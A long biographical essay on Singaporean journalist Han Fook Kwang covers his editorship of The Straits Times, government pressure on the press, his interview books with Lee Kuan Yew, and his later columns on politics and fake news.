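# Han Fook Kwang, editor of The Straits Times, co-author of books on Lee Kuan Yew, and columnist

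## From engineering to editor of The Straits Times

Han Fook Kwang is a Singaporean journalist who edited The Straits Times, the country's main English-language daily newspaper, from 2002 to 2012. He became a journalist after earning a degree in mechanical engineering and working on transport as a civil servant for about a decade. He also co-wrote two books based on long interviews with Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, and has written many columns on politics and policy. His accounts of how the press and government deal with each other have some authority because he worked for the government before running the newspaper it cared about most.

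Singapore's government has considerable legal power over the country's newspapers. The former editor-in-chief Cheong Yip Seng told Stephanie Garcia (2012), in *Would Western Values Really Have Worked?*, an interview for the website Asia Media, that every paper has to renew its publishing licence each year, under a rule that dates from British colonial days, and that foreigners may not own newspapers. The Newspaper and Printing Presses Act 1974 also gives the government, in effect, a veto over who edits a paper. It requires newspaper companies to issue management shares, which only people with government approval may hold, and each share carries 200 votes on the appointment or dismissal of directors and staff. In Han's day, The Straits Times belonged to Singapore Press Holdings (SPH), which three publishing companies formed by merger in 1984. Its chairmen tended to come from public life. Hoe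 (2026), in *What You Didn't Know About the Straits Times*, mentions S.R. Nathan, a career civil servant, and Tony Tan, who had been deputy prime minister until 2005 and chaired SPH until June 2011. According to Freedom House's *Freedom of the Press 2012* (2012), nearly all print and broadcast outlets were owned or controlled by the state or by companies with close ties to the People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed since 1959.

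### From Leeds to the newsroom

Han described how he came to work in newspapers in a May 2012 interview with Garcia, *The Asia Media Interview with Han Fook Kwang*. In 1972 he won a British government scholarship, under a scheme to help Third World countries, to study mechanical engineering. He could not have afforded a British university otherwise, and almost all the scholarships on offer were for engineering because Singapore needed engineers for its new industries. He studied at Leeds under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme, according to his official biography at RSIS, the Singapore think tank and graduate school where he later became a senior fellow. Thermodynamics did not hold his interest, and he told Garcia that the football in Leeds was more exciting.

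He joined the civil service and worked mainly on urban transport. Han told Garcia he stayed nine years, while the RSIS biography lists ten years in the Administrative Service, the senior policy-making branch. The difference may be due to rounding. The Singapore government also paid for his master's degree in public administration at Harvard.

Singapore taxes motorists heavily to keep its roads clear, and part of Han's job was to reply for the government when they complained in letters to The Straits Times. The paper hired him in 1989, and he later heard that one reason was that its editors already knew his writing from those replies. He jokes to students that if they write to newspapers, they may end up editing one. The paper first noticed him as someone who could put the government's case well, which bears on later complaints about where its editors came from.

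He began as a leader writer, writing the editorials that give the paper's opinion, and became political editor in 1995. He learned more about the government from the newsroom than he had while working for it. He had known little beyond transport as an official, but now he might cover housing one day and something quite different the next week. On 31 August 2002, The Straits Times' *Weekly Overseas Edition* (2002) announced that Han, then 49, would become editor the following Monday.

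Han almost certainly succeeded Leslie Fong as editor. Zhuang, writing about the paper's design, calls Fong "then editor" at the time of its 1998 relaunch, and a photograph caption in the National Archives of Singapore's *Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong as Guest of Honour* (2002) still lists him as editor on 16 March 2002, less than six months before Han's appointment. Campaign Asia's *Former ST editor to head SPH after Tham retires* later describes Fong as a former editor who had become editor-at-large. Garcia's introduction to the 2012 interview instead names Cheong as Han's predecessor. Cheong was certainly the dominant figure at the paper, but he held a different post by then. He had become editor of The Straits Times in 1979, and from 1987 to 2006 he was editor-in-chief of SPH's English and Malay newspapers division, with Fong as editor under him, according to the paper's coverage of his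 memoirs by Chan (2012), in *OB Markers My Straits Times Story*, and others.

Han ran the daily paper under a superior, which matters in assigning credit or blame. Cheong remained above him until Cheong retired in December 2006, and the posts of editor and editor-in-chief were still separate in 2012, when Patrick Daniel was editor-in-chief (Mothership, 2022).

### Two editorial disputes

In June 2007 Han had to explain why two journalists, one of them from his paper, had given up a source. The broking firm Tullett Prebon had sued a rival, BGC International, for $66.4 million for allegedly poaching staff, and the two had settled on confidential terms. Reuters, and then The Straits Times and its sister paper The Business Times, published figures for the settlement from unnamed sources. BGC went to the High Court to make SPH hand over 12 items of information. SPH fought the request and got the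 list cut to three, but these included the source's name, and the journalists complied when the court ordered disclosure. If they had refused, they would have faced a fine or jail, and might then have faced the same order again. The Straits Times' *Editor says ST will fight bids to name sources* (2007) reported that Han told a forum on the case that this was SPH's first such defeat in his 18 years there, and that the paper would go on resisting.

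In BiblioAsia's *Negotiating OB Markers When Running the Straits Times* (2025), a National Library podcast, Cheong recalled a similar case in which he refused to tell the Ministry of Defence who had leaked the news that Lee Hsien Loong, Lee Kuan Yew's son and a future prime minister, was leaving the army. He was ready to plead guilty and go to jail, but the ministry let him off with a reprimand. The comparison is a little unfair to Han, since Cheong faced a ministry's lawyer, not a court order. Even so, after the 2007 ruling a source could expect the paper to resist disclosure but to name the source if it lost.

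A much bigger row came in 2009 over Aware, a well-known women's rights group. A team of newcomers won control at its annual meeting on 28 March, backed by voters who had mostly joined in recent months. The Straits Times learned of this on 6 April, ran its first report on 10 April and then covered the affair at great length. Its reporters found that several of the new leaders had written to the press against homosexuality and that several attended the same Anglican church. In late May two members of Parliament attacked the coverage. Thio Li-ann, a nominated member, called the reporting biased, though she did not name the paper. Sin Boon Ann of the PAP accused the press of framing the episode as a religious one.

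Han replied on 30 May in a signed article in The Straits Times. He explained that he had not wanted to write it because newspapers should not become players in the stories they cover. He defended the coverage mostly by setting out the order of events. For almost a month after the meeting, the new leaders would not talk. Reporters telephoned, sent written questions when asked to, and got no answers. The first new president refused to say anything until the day she confirmed her resignation, after 11 days in the job. Han conceded that the early reports leaned towards the old leadership, but said this was only because the other side kept silent. When the newcomers held a press conference on 23 April, the paper put it on page one. At that press conference, Thio Su Mien, a senior lawyer who went to the same church, came forward as the group's mentor. Han admitted that his reporters should have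 pressed the old leaders harder about the sexuality programme that Aware ran in schools, a failing that an internal review had identified.

The article convincingly explains that one side's words were missing from the paper because that side stayed silent. It is less convincing about how much space the story got, which Han put down to its unusual twists. The affair is also poor evidence of independence from the government, because the editor and the cabinet were on the same side on this story. Although Han was answering a member of the ruling party, he could quote Deputy Prime Minister Wong Kan Seng, who had told the paper that the government itself was worried about religion entering the dispute.

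### Pressure from the government

Garcia asked Han whether he had ever worried that a story would get him into trouble with the government, and Han called that an occupational hazard. Some stories would always cause problems, he said, and if none did, the paper was probably not doing its job, but it could not carry on if every story did. He described a government that was sometimes "overly anxious" to get its side out and tried to influence editors, though he credited it with doing so through reasoned discussion. His house rule was that the government, like anyone else in the news, always got space for its side of the story. He also thought there was a limit to the pressure, because readers who saw the paper as a mouthpiece would leave it for the internet, and it would then be no use to the government either.

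Some of his own staff had given a harsher account. In 2009 the US embassy in Singapore wrote a cable titled "Journalists frustrated by press controls", which WikiLeaks published in 2011 and Jeffrey Oon (2011) reported on for Yahoo. In it, Chua Chin Hon, by then the paper's US bureau chief, was reported as saying that ministers routinely called editors to get the coverage they wanted, and that the editors had been vetted for pro-government leanings and "groomed to toe the line". His example was a run of sympathetic articles about retirees who had lost their savings in the 2008 collapse of Lehman Brothers, which appeared shortly before the government decided to help them. A second reporter, Lynn Lee, described an argument over the death of the opposition politician J.B. Jeyaretnam that same year, in which the editors agreed to cover the funeral extensively but would not limit the space for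 tributes from Singapore's leaders. Those tributes took up a good part of the coverage.

That is how reporters saw Han's house rule. Lee told Yahoo that the cable took her remarks out of context. She said reporters and editors did discuss how to write stories, and the editors had the final word, but she believed they did what was best for readers even under government pressure over tone. The cable calls for caution because it is a diplomat's note of private conversations and Chua named no one. But Han was the editor at the time, so a claim about all the paper's editors included him.

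Outside critics were less restrained. The Singaporean blog sudhirtv (2011), in *The problem with Singapore's media*, complained of a pro-government bias and excessive self-censorship. The opposition politician Chee Soon Juan (Chee, in *The Media*) quotes an American columnist who resigned from the paper in 2004 and said that its editors had virtually no background in journalism and that key ones came from the bureaucracy and the security services. Ellis (2001), in *Climate control in the Singapore Press*, had already written about former intelligence operatives in the newsroom. The columnist's charge only partly fits Han, who came from the bureaucracy but by 2004 had been a journalist for 15 years, longer than he had been an official.

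The most detailed evidence comes from Cheong, whose memoir, *OB Markers*, appeared in October 2012. The title is short for "out-of-bounds markers", a golfing term that Singaporeans use for the limits on public speech. Most of what he describes happened before Han became editor. He recalls a "knuckleduster" period in the 1960s and 1970s, when Lee Kuan Yew threatened journalists who crossed him, followed by a gentler "hard sell" from the late 1980s. Elections were especially difficult for the paper. After the PAP comfortably won all seven by-elections in 1979, Lee still rebuked the paper in front of about 1,000 guests for treating the contest like "a cockfight". Cheong wrote that during his own years at the top, the government usually answered troublesome columnists privately or on the letters page, and pressed him to drop one on only a few occasions. He told BiblioAsia that he also refused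 when Lee wanted an editor at The Straits Times removed, and that Lee did not press the matter.

Yet Cheong himself became editor-in-chief because of such a demand. In January 1987 he was promoted after Lee, furious that the paper had played down Malay anger over a visit by Israel's president, insisted on new editorial leadership. Cheong's view of how an editor survives under such a government is close to Han's. Cheong reasoned that The Straits Times was useless to Lee without credibility, and that talented journalists would leave if they could print only the official opinion, which gave the newsroom bargaining power.

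Reviewers drew different lessons from the memoir. Tambyah (2013), in *Lee Kuan Yew's Taming of the Press*, read it as a guide to press control and self-censorship. A former Straits Times correspondent and friend of Cheong's, writing in The Phnom Penh Post's *Editor not telling all*, thought Cheong had resisted on the rare occasions when he saw a chance of changing Lee's mind and had otherwise obeyed. The reviewer also complained that the book omitted the 1987 detention of alleged Marxist conspirators. Chan reported the company's reply at the launch, where Daniel, who chaired the publisher, said that talk of a docile, government-controlled press "did not accord with reality" and that the knuckleduster days were over. Cheong asked how a docile paper could have had so many confrontations. A later editor went further than Han ever did. In Must Share News' *The Straits Times editor says Government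 interference doesn't exist in podcast*, he describes a relationship in which each side listens to the other, which in his view is not censorship.

Han, Chua and Cheong all say that ministers pressed editors for the coverage they wanted, but they disagree about why editors went along. According to Han, the government had to persuade them, while Chua says the system had already chosen people who would not need much persuading. It is impossible to tell which is right from the printed paper, because either process could produce the same front page. The 1974 Act supports Chua's account, since a government with a veto over editors has less need to argue with them. Cheong's refusals support Han's, as does his point that no government can keep replacing editors indefinitely without wrecking the paper. Han probably had real room to argue over individual stories but much less over the paper's general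 stance, which Cheong cheerfully said was pro-establishment in his own time.

### The internet and the handover

By the end of Han's editorship, the readers he worried about losing had online alternatives. The PAP lost a sizeable share of the vote in the general election of May 2011. In *Singapore*, a media review for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Carthew and Winkelmann thought social media had played a role. Freedom House rated the Singapore press "Not Free" for that year but noted a small improvement, because social media and other online sources had given many voters their first real look at opposition candidates. P.N. Balji, a former chief editor of the rival paper Today, told Oon that the old media now had to publish stories that broke online, something he had not seen five years earlier.

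Han responded by following readers onto whatever devices they used. By 2012 SPH had put The Straits Times on the iPad, the iPhone and Android phones. It also ran two newer ventures, the citizen journalism site Stomp and the video news service Razor TV. Han described these as company projects. He expected technology to change how newspapers presented information, but not the values behind good journalism. He thought professional skill would keep papers alive because it was hard to explain things like the Eurozone crisis to readers in Asia, and that newspapers would be in serious trouble if any blogger could do it. He still had great faith in print and believed SPH could succeed on paper, online and on phones at the same time.

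This was too hopeful as a business forecast. Hoe recounts how search engines and social media took the advertising. SPH passed its newspapers to SPH Media Trust, a not-for-profit company, and Cheong told BiblioAsia that the government now has to help fund The Straits Times. News came in October 2025 that Stomp would merge with The New Paper, a former tabloid that had gone fully digital.

Han was no longer editor when he gave Garcia that forecast. Campaign Asia's *SPH's Han named managing editor; Fernandez to return* reported on 30 November 2011 that Warren Fernandez would come back as editor in February 2012 and Han would become managing editor of SPH's English and Malay newspapers division. Fernandez had joined the paper in 1990 as a political reporter, risen to deputy editor and gone to Royal Dutch Shell in 2008. Han insisted to Garcia that he had "not really left the paper". His new post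 covered three English papers and a Malay one, and it freed him from the daily edition to think about longer-term problems, such as how to produce news that people would pay for when so much of it was free.

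## The two books with Lee Kuan Yew

Han's two books with Lee Kuan Yew are based on two rounds of interviews, the first in 1994 and 1995 and the second in 2008 and 2009. The interviews took about 62 hours over 29 sessions. Han was political editor of The Straits Times when the first book appeared and editor when the second did. Lee had stepped down as prime minister in 1990 but stayed in the cabinet until 2011, so both times Han and his colleagues were questioning a serving minister, who also had strong views about their newspaper.

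### The Man and His Ideas

Han wrote *Lee Kuan Yew: The Man and His Ideas* with two colleagues, Warren Fernandez and Sumiko Tan. Times Editions and The Straits Times Press published it in 1998. Fernandez was then the paper's assistant political editor and Tan was assistant editor of two of its feature sections, according to Marshall Cavendish, which published a new edition in 2015. Han, Fernandez and Tan (1998) write that they read more than 2,000 of Lee's speeches, the earliest from his student days in Britain in 1950, and chose seven subjects on which they thought his ideas had changed Singapore, including good government, the economy, law and order, and the media. They then interviewed him 13 times, for about 30 hours, about where those ideas came from and whether experience had altered them. They wrote that no one had yet interviewed Lee so extensively.

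SPH's leaders supported the project. In their acknowledgements, the authors thank its executive chairman, Lim Kim San, who had served in Lee's cabinet, and Cheong, the editor-in-chief. They also thank Lee for his "advice and encouragement throughout". Several people helped with research and read drafts, but the authors name only one, a Straits Times journalist. They do not say whether Lee saw the text before publication.

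The first three chapters follow Lee's life up to Singapore's separation from Malaysia in 1965. The next seven cover his ideas, followed by one on his private life, and the last part of the book reprints 46 speeches. Each chapter alternates between the authors' narrative and long extracts in Lee's words. Extracts from their interviews have no source line, while those from speeches end with the occasion and date. Readers can therefore compare what Lee remembered in the 1990s with what he had said in public decades earlier, though this takes some attention because the narrative moves between the two without comment.

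The interviews add most on Lee's youth. He was an 18-year-old student when Japan attacked in December 1941. He later took a job in the occupiers' propaganda department, where he filled the gaps in garbled reports from Allied news agencies, so he knew that Japan was losing the war. Expecting a last stand in Singapore, he resigned and planned to take his family to grow vegetables in the Malayan highlands. Then a lift operator warned him that someone had pulled his security file. He stayed in Singapore, and the secret police followed him for about three months. Lee said in the interviews that he learned how power works during these years. The Japanese controlled jobs, food and permits, and most people bowed to them because they had to live. Han and his co-authors trace Lee's whole career from the occupation, which they say made him decide to become a politician. In their account, his battles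 with the communists then hardened him, and the break with Malaysia explains how he governed.

The book develops Lee's economic argument most fully. In 1965 Singapore had two million people and had lost the hinterland it used to trade for. Many development economists then held that multinational companies exploited poor countries for cheap labour and raw materials. Lee replied that Singapore had no raw materials to take and that nobody else wanted its labour. If foreign companies hired its workers, he argued, they would learn a trade while earning a wage. His government offered tax breaks and cheap leases on land, and let companies take their profits home. Between 1965 and 1975 foreign-owned assets in manufacturing grew from $157 million to more than $3.7 billion. Lee said he judged any policy by asking "Does it work?" and had no interest in theories.

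Lee made a fairly sweeping claim to Han and his co-authors. He said that a population grows until it runs out of resources, and that a country can then escape by conquest, trade or better technology. His example of technology was the high-rise flat, without which he thought three million people could not have lived in Singapore.

Lee's doubts about democracy rested on similar reasoning. He had watched one newly independent country after another fail under one-man-one-vote. In a passage from the book quoted by the Singapore weekly tabla!, he says ordinary people care more about homes, medicine, jobs and schools. Han and his co-authors defend him, arguing that he already held these doubts in the early 1960s, so they cannot be the excuse of a man trying to cling to office. But by their own dating he had just won power when he formed them, so the early date does not settle what his motives were.

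Han and his co-authors say the book is "not a critique" and that they leave criticism to people better qualified. That is a fair limit, but they do not quite keep to it, because their introduction makes a case for Lee. They say that he is of course not always right, but that he can point to the fact that "Singapore has worked for 38 years". However, a country's success cannot show which of its leader's ideas produced it. They mention that Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich on much the same economic principles. Those places had very different politics, so comparing Singapore with them would have been a good way to test Lee's views on the press or the opposition.

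The choice of whom to quote is a bigger limitation. In a passage headed "Taming the unions", Lee accuses three left-wing union leaders of the 1950s and 1960s, including Lim Chin Siong, of wanting to wreck the economy so that communism could take over. All three were alive at the time of the interviews, but the passage includes no reply from any of them. The authors also ask there how Lee turned the unions round, which assumes that the unions needed to change.

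In *Lee Kuan Yew: The Beliefs Behind the Man* (2000), Michael Barr took up the job that Han and his colleagues had declined. He corresponded with and interviewed Lee's old associates. Georgetown University Press's summary presents the book as the first to analyse the origins and substance of Lee's political thought, and lists British and Chinese racism and elitism among the influences on him. Barr could examine how other people had influenced Lee's ideas, whereas the 1998 book mostly gives Lee's own explanation of them.

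### Hard Truths

Han worked on the second book, *Lee Kuan Yew: Hard Truths to Keep Singapore Going*, with a larger team from The Straits Times: Zuraidah Ibrahim, Chua Mui Hoong, Lydia Lim, Ignatius Low, Rachel Lin and Robin Chan. Singapore Management University (SMU, 2011) counted 16 interviews between December 2008 and October 2009. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, they totalled 32 hours and took place at the Istana, the presidential residence, where Lee had his office. Straits Times Press published the 458-page book with a DVD of scenes from the interviews. A photograph in Jakarta Globe's *Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew Urges Muslims to 'Be Less Strict'* (2011) shows Lee speaking at the launch on 21 January 2011.

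This time the journalists wanted to put to Lee the doubts of younger Singaporeans, who had grown up in a rich country and were less inclined than their parents to believe it could all collapse. The questions the publisher advertised included why Lee was so hard on his opponents, whether the PAP could ever lose power, and whether its younger leaders were good enough. Each chapter opens with an introduction by the journalists and continues as questions and answers. The 1998 book had mostly kept Lee's answers and dropped the questions, so the new format let readers see what the interviewers had asked and what they had left unchallenged.

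Lee's main theme was that Singapore was still fragile. *The elder in his labyrinth*, Ghoshal's review for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, sets out his reasoning. Lee argued that defence depends on a strong economy, and that both depend on a united and educated population. Because talent is scarce on a small island, he thought the government must pay ministers very well to attract it, and any serious opposition party would have to recruit from the same small pool. Lee admitted that the PAP could lose. He also still believed that genes affect talent and that no government could ignore biological differences between races and sexes.

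When asked whether Singapore was really so vulnerable, Lee replied that otherwise it would have no reason to spend 5 to 6 per cent of its GDP on defence every year. "Are we mad?" he added. The argument is weak. His own government had set the defence budget, so the spending shows that ministers believed in the danger, which no one doubted, but not that the danger was real.

In another exchange, the questioner had the advantage. Rachel Lin, at 25 the youngest of the seven, conducted the interview for a chapter called "Not Your Average Grandad". Plate (2011), in *Open-minded self-review*, a column for The Korea Times, describes how she asked Lee, who was in his mid-eighties, about homosexuality, love at first sight, films, gothic rock and tattoos. At times Lee admitted that he had little idea what she was talking about, but she carried on. Warning him that "this may be a bit shocking", she explained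 that many young Singaporeans were getting tattoos inspired by Japanese gangsters, the yakuza. Here she was explaining Singapore to Lee, who could not fall back on an answer he had been giving for 40 years, and Plate thought him no match for her.

Ghoshal was unimpressed by the same chapter. He found that Lee made it hard for the questioners to interrupt, and that "the private side remains private". Both reviewers may be right. Lin got Lee away from his usual subjects, but Lee risked nothing by giving a bewildered answer about tattoos.

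### The dispute over Muslims and integration

Lee's answers about Islam did him some harm. In the book he said, "we can integrate all religions and races except Islam". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported two days after the launch that he had urged Singapore's Muslims to "be less strict on Islamic observances" so that they could mix more easily with others. He granted that they caused no trouble socially, but he thought they remained "distinct and separate", while members of other communities more readily made friends with and married people from outside their own. He believed that integration had been going well until what he called the surge of Islam. Most of Singapore's Muslims are Malays, a minority in a mainly Chinese country, and Lee had spent much of his career insisting on racial harmony.

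In a public statement, *AMP Responds to Comments by Minister Mentor Lee Kuan Yew*, the Association of Muslim Professionals said it "deeply regrets" his remarks on religious practice and on the gaps between Malay-Muslims and other Singaporeans. Berita Harian, the Malay daily, printed an excerpt. The government then somewhat distanced itself from Lee. Yaacob Ibrahim, the minister in charge of Muslim affairs, said that Singapore was a secular country that protected Muslims' right to practise their religion. A day later Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong, Lee's son, praised Muslims for their contribution to social integration. Malaysia Chronicle's *Hsien Loong* (2011) reported this on 31 January under a headline that described the elder Lee's remarks as his personal views.

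Lee himself said on 8 March that he stood corrected. TimesLIVE (2011) reported a statement in which he called his remarks "out of date" and said he had made them "probably two or three years ago". Ministers and members of Parliament had since told him that Malays had made special efforts to integrate, especially after the attacks of September 2001.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. Lee gave the interviews between December 2008 and October 2009, so the remarks were between about 17 and 27 months old. The attacks that supposedly prompted the change had happened more than seven years before the first interview. If Malays had been making special efforts since then, Lee was already wrong when he spoke. His colleagues had probably persuaded him that the remarks were doing harm, and a general election was only two months away.

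Han and his co-authors do not seem to have commented publicly on the dispute. They had kept the remarks in the book, although 15 months passed between the last interview and the launch. In a description reproduced in Open Library's *Lee Kuan Yew*, the publisher had promised an "unvarnished" and politically incorrect Lee and written, "He does not recant," but Lee did so within seven weeks of the launch.

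### Access and its price

Han told Garcia in 2012 that one of the pleasures of journalism was being able to ask anyone any question. Sceptics doubted that this applied to Lee, because his government had a hold over the interviewers' newspaper and they needed him to keep coming to the interviews. Ghoshal noted that Singapore's press was not free and detected a wariness towards Lee throughout *Hard Truths*. He thought the deference might have come from pressure, or from the sincere awe of people who had lived their whole lives in a country Lee had shaped.

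Plate, an American journalist and academic, made the case for the book. He admired Lin's nerve, and even more the journalists' introductions, which asked whether Singapore's growth could last and whether the country was on the right course. He argued that no totalitarian society could have produced such a free-wheeling self-examination. That is a very low standard, since few serious critics called Singapore totalitarian and Plate himself was happy to let people call it "soft" authoritarian. He also acknowledged that many residents doubted whether the book offered full disclosure, and said that he could not settle the question. He was not quite disinterested, having published his own book of conversations with Lee the year before.

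The row over Islam is better evidence for the books than Plate's argument. If Lee had wanted only flattery, he would not have sat for those interviews, and journalists who wanted only to please him would have cut the passage. Because they printed it, Muslim organisations could answer a belief that Lee might otherwise have voiced only in private, and he had to take it back. Neither Ghoshal nor Plate mentions Lee having a right to approve the text, but if he did, he let the passage stand.

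Even so, Lee's candour does not answer the complaint about the questions. He had been blunt in public for half a century and hardly needed interviewers to draw it out. But he seldom faced one who had the other side's evidence and kept pressing him, and the passage on the unions in the 1998 book shows how much can be left out as a result. *Hard Truths* did better because it printed the questions. Both books are excellent sources for what Lee believed but much less reliable on whether he was right. Anyone using them to judge that also needs Barr or the memories of Lee's opponents.

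### Han's own verdicts on Lee

Han worked with Lee again on *One Man's View of the World* (2013), leading the team as managing editor. The book drew on interviews from 2012 about international affairs. After Lee died in March 2015, Han began to write about Lee's ideas under his own name. In *What's next for Singapore after Lee Kuan Yew?*, written less than two weeks after the death, Han (2015) thought most people now believed that Singapore would survive without Lee, and that they would disagree only about how the country would change.

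Han gave a fuller judgement in a commentary on Lee's foreign policy for RSIS on 1 April 2019. He began by noting that Lee, in the 2012 interviews, had not foreseen Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency or Mahathir Mohamad's return to power in Malaysia at 92. But Han considered him mostly right about the larger forces, since Lee had been convinced that the European Union could not continue in its present form and that America would stay on top for a long time. That assessment is generous, because almost any change to the European Union would have borne out the first prediction, and the second has no date by which it could be proved wrong.

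Han then picked out four parts of Lee's approach that he thought were still relevant but under growing strain. The first was a strong defence, which together with security and diplomacy took 30 per cent of government spending that year. The second was having several big powers active in the region, with Lee arguing that a small country with two trees can choose its shade. The third was cultivating foreign leaders in person. Lee did this most successfully with President Suharto of Indonesia, after a terrible start in 1968 when Singapore executed two Indonesian saboteurs. The fourth was Lee's belief that Singapore must be cleaner and better run than its neighbours or it would be finished. On this last point, Han added that he saw the greatest threat to Lee's vision inside Singapore, where people and government might fail to keep up their standards while other countries closed the gap.

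On 15 September 2023, the day before the centenary of Lee's birth, the broadcaster CNA published Han's commentary *Singapore was Built on Lee Kuan Yew's Ideas*. In it, Han (2023) asked which of those ideas were still relevant, the kind of question he had left to others in 1998.

He also wrote a centenary column for the South China Morning Post, *What would Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew say ...*, in which he tested Lee's forecasts about China and America against events. Lee had thought the two could avoid war, in part because both had nuclear weapons and no bitter ideological quarrel divided them. Han observed that their quarrel now had a distinct ideological undertone, and wondered whether Lee had been too hopeful. He imagined how alarmed Lee would have been rather than answering directly. A weakness of this approach is that a writer can update a dead man's forecast without saying whether it was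 wrong.

On Taiwan, Han sided with Lee more openly. Lee had believed that America would not fight for the island, because China would keep coming back to fight until it won. An American scholar had recently assured Han that America would fight. Han doubted that this would have changed Lee's mind, and added his own view that Americans were tired of unwinnable wars.

Han was less comfortable with Lee's views on genes. In *Hard Truths*, Lee extended them from individuals to countries, arguing that a tribe joining a fight between two others will probably side with the one it shares genes with. He therefore expected the shift of power from America to China to be more disruptive than the earlier one from white Britain to white America. Lee said he had formed this view through observation, including during the Japanese occupation, and had read the sociobiologist Edward Wilson only later. Han found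 it revealing and "a little disconcerting". He called it entirely in keeping with Lee's forthright way of tackling problems, but did not say whether he thought it was true.

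## Columns, the RSIS fellowship and the place of technology

Han began writing regularly for The Sunday Times, the Sunday edition of The Straits Times, in mid-2012, a few months after he stepped down as editor. His first column, "The trouble with $2,200 bikes and $600 chairs", was about public unhappiness that the National Parks Board had bought expensive bicycles for its staff. Han (2016) recalled that it brought him many emails. One reader admitted to being "often baffled when confronted by the statistics and rationalisation" that government spokespersons offered, and the message made a deep impression on Han.

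He was still managing editor in 2013, when his last book with Lee came out, but by June 2016 his byline read editor-at-large, a title for a senior journalist who writes and advises but doesn't run the daily paper. That month he published a collection of his columns, *Singapore in Transition: Hope, Anxiety and Question Marks*. Mothership's *Bet you $25 you can't name the ST editor who is respected* (2016) reported that a bookseller's website carried praise for his writing from Sylvia Lim, who chaired the opposition Workers' Party. She liked his sense that there is "validity in the non-official or contrarian narrative". Booksellers do not post hostile comments, but it is still unusual for an opposition leader to endorse a former editor of a newspaper that critics often called pro-government.

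RSIS published his first commentary, on a divided America, on 11 November 2016, three days after Donald Trump's first election. Han had probably joined as a senior fellow by then. RSIS gives his research interest as the Singapore identity and how it has changed and might evolve. Judging by the titles of the 15 commentaries on his profile, he has written little about this for RSIS. Only two mention identity, and about half are on foreign affairs, especially America and China. He writes about identity more in his newspaper columns, which have covered race, religion, immigration and what makes Singaporeans insecure. RSIS also lists him as a board member of the Charity Council, the Building and Construction Authority (a government agency) and Raffles Institution (a well-known school).

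Ministers took Han's columns seriously enough to answer them. Tan (2018), in *2 young ministers take on ST's editor-at-large*, named Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean among those who had already replied to him. The latest were two younger ministers, who wanted to explain why they had to respond to assertions by the historian P.J. Thum. Tan was unsure that they had explained this adequately. Han had once written such replies for the government himself. Cheong had described the replies as routine, so they suggest that Han was sometimes a nuisance but do not show that anyone tried to stop him.

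### The move to CNA

Han's last Straits Times column on the RSIS list of his op-eds, "Don't Treat the Poor as Needy and Helpless", appeared on 7 May 2023. On 23 May CNA published his argument that Singapore needed a contest in that year's presidential election, and every later title on the list is from CNA. RSIS gives no reason for the change. His listed columns for the newspaper had already fallen from 20 in 2019 to nine in 2022. The move did not take him to a publisher further from the government, since CNA's owner, Mediacorp, belongs to the state investment company Temasek.

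It is less clear when he stopped being editor-at-large. RSIS still gave him the title in September 2023, in a note on *Why the 2023 Presidential Election Results are Politically Significant* (2023), which he wrote for CNA. His RSIS profile still uses it and lists work from as late as April 2025. But the author's note to a January 2025 commentary describes him only as a veteran newspaper editor and RSIS fellow. He had probably given up the title by then, and nobody had removed it from his profile.

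He has stayed with CNA since. On 10 October 2026 it published a commentary by Han (2026), *Rules preventing public servants' misuse of confidential information must be stricter*, about checks on whether officials had used inside information for personal benefit. He stressed that the checks had found nothing illegal so far, but found it galling that such misuse might have happened without anyone knowing.

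### What the columns are about

The RSIS list has 93 op-ed titles from 18 March 2018 to 25 May 2024, 82 from The Straits Times and 11 from CNA. The totals below count each op-ed under one subject, based on its title alone.

| Subject | Titles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's politics, leaders and government | 24 | "Ministers, Please Speak Plainly to the People" |
| Covid-19 | 15 | "COVID-19: Make Sure the $93b is Well Spent" |
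| The economy, transport, housing and medical costs | 15 | "Funding Public Transport: Is It Time to Relook the Model?" |
| Society, poverty and identity | 14 | "Let's Talk About Race, But Not Just About Race" |
| Foreign affairs | 13 | "Ukraine War: A Warning on Great Power Rivalry" |
| Technology | 3 | "Singapore Needs to Get Smarter about Digital World" |
| The news media | 2 | "Readers Want a Newspaper That Connects Emotionally" |
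| Other | 7 | "What is Beauty? I Went Round the World to Find Out" |

Nine of the 24 political titles mention either the next prime minister or the "4G", the fourth generation of PAP leaders, who were preparing to take over. Han also often returned to his baffled reader's complaint. In 2018 he asked ministers to speak plainly, in 2019 he wondered whether a brilliant policy could be simpler, and in 2022 he asked whether Singapore needed a Plain Language Act. Four titles are about transport, his old field.

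Seven of his 11 titles at CNA are about politics, compared with 17 of 82 at The Straits Times. The news probably explains much of the difference, since Singapore held a presidential election and changed its prime minister in his first year at CNA.

Three titles, or about 3 per cent, are on technology: the digital-world column of August 2018 and two on online falsehoods in 2019. A looser definition would bring the total to seven by adding those on video refereeing in football, electric scooters and similar devices, the future of work, and Singapore's law against foreign interference, which covers online campaigns among other things. The list is incomplete and omits Han's *Make banks pay for phishing scam losses*, which RSIS posted in January 2022, so the true number is a little higher. His profile also includes a 2020 report on an RSIS workshop on geopolitics and technology. Even so, technology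 has been a minor subject for him, and he has written about it mostly in connection with the news media and the government's response to events.

### Fake news and its new gatekeepers

Han made his fullest argument about technology in RSIS's *Can Governments Stop Fake News?* (2017). He thought laws against fake news would have limited success. The 2016 American election had alarmed governments. Facebook users had reportedly shared one false story, that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, a million times, and some people suspected foreign governments of trying to influence the result, though Han called this unproven. Germany was planning to fine social media companies up to 500,000 euros if they failed to act on fake news, a British parliamentary committee was investigating the issue, and Singapore had announced that it was studying the issue too.

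Some of his reasons were practical. Many of the dubious sites were abroad, beyond the reach of governments that wanted to punish them. Facebook and Google could check only a few of the most blatant stories, which would soon turn up elsewhere. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and WeChat spread even more news than Facebook, he wrote, and were harder to police because their users form and re-form chat groups instantly.

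But he thought the main obstacle was the readers. People buy and sell fake watches and illegal drugs secretly, so the police and a watchful public can deal with them. Fake news is meant to attract attention, and ordinary citizens pass it around. They once took their news from editors who chose what to publish, but now they decide for themselves what to delete and what to send to friends, and Han believed they would not lightly give up this independence. A government that tried to censor fake news would be confronting millions of consumers as well as its producers. He granted that the internet had also brought more scams, pornography and hatred, but thought the good far outweighed the bad and doubted his readers would want to go back.

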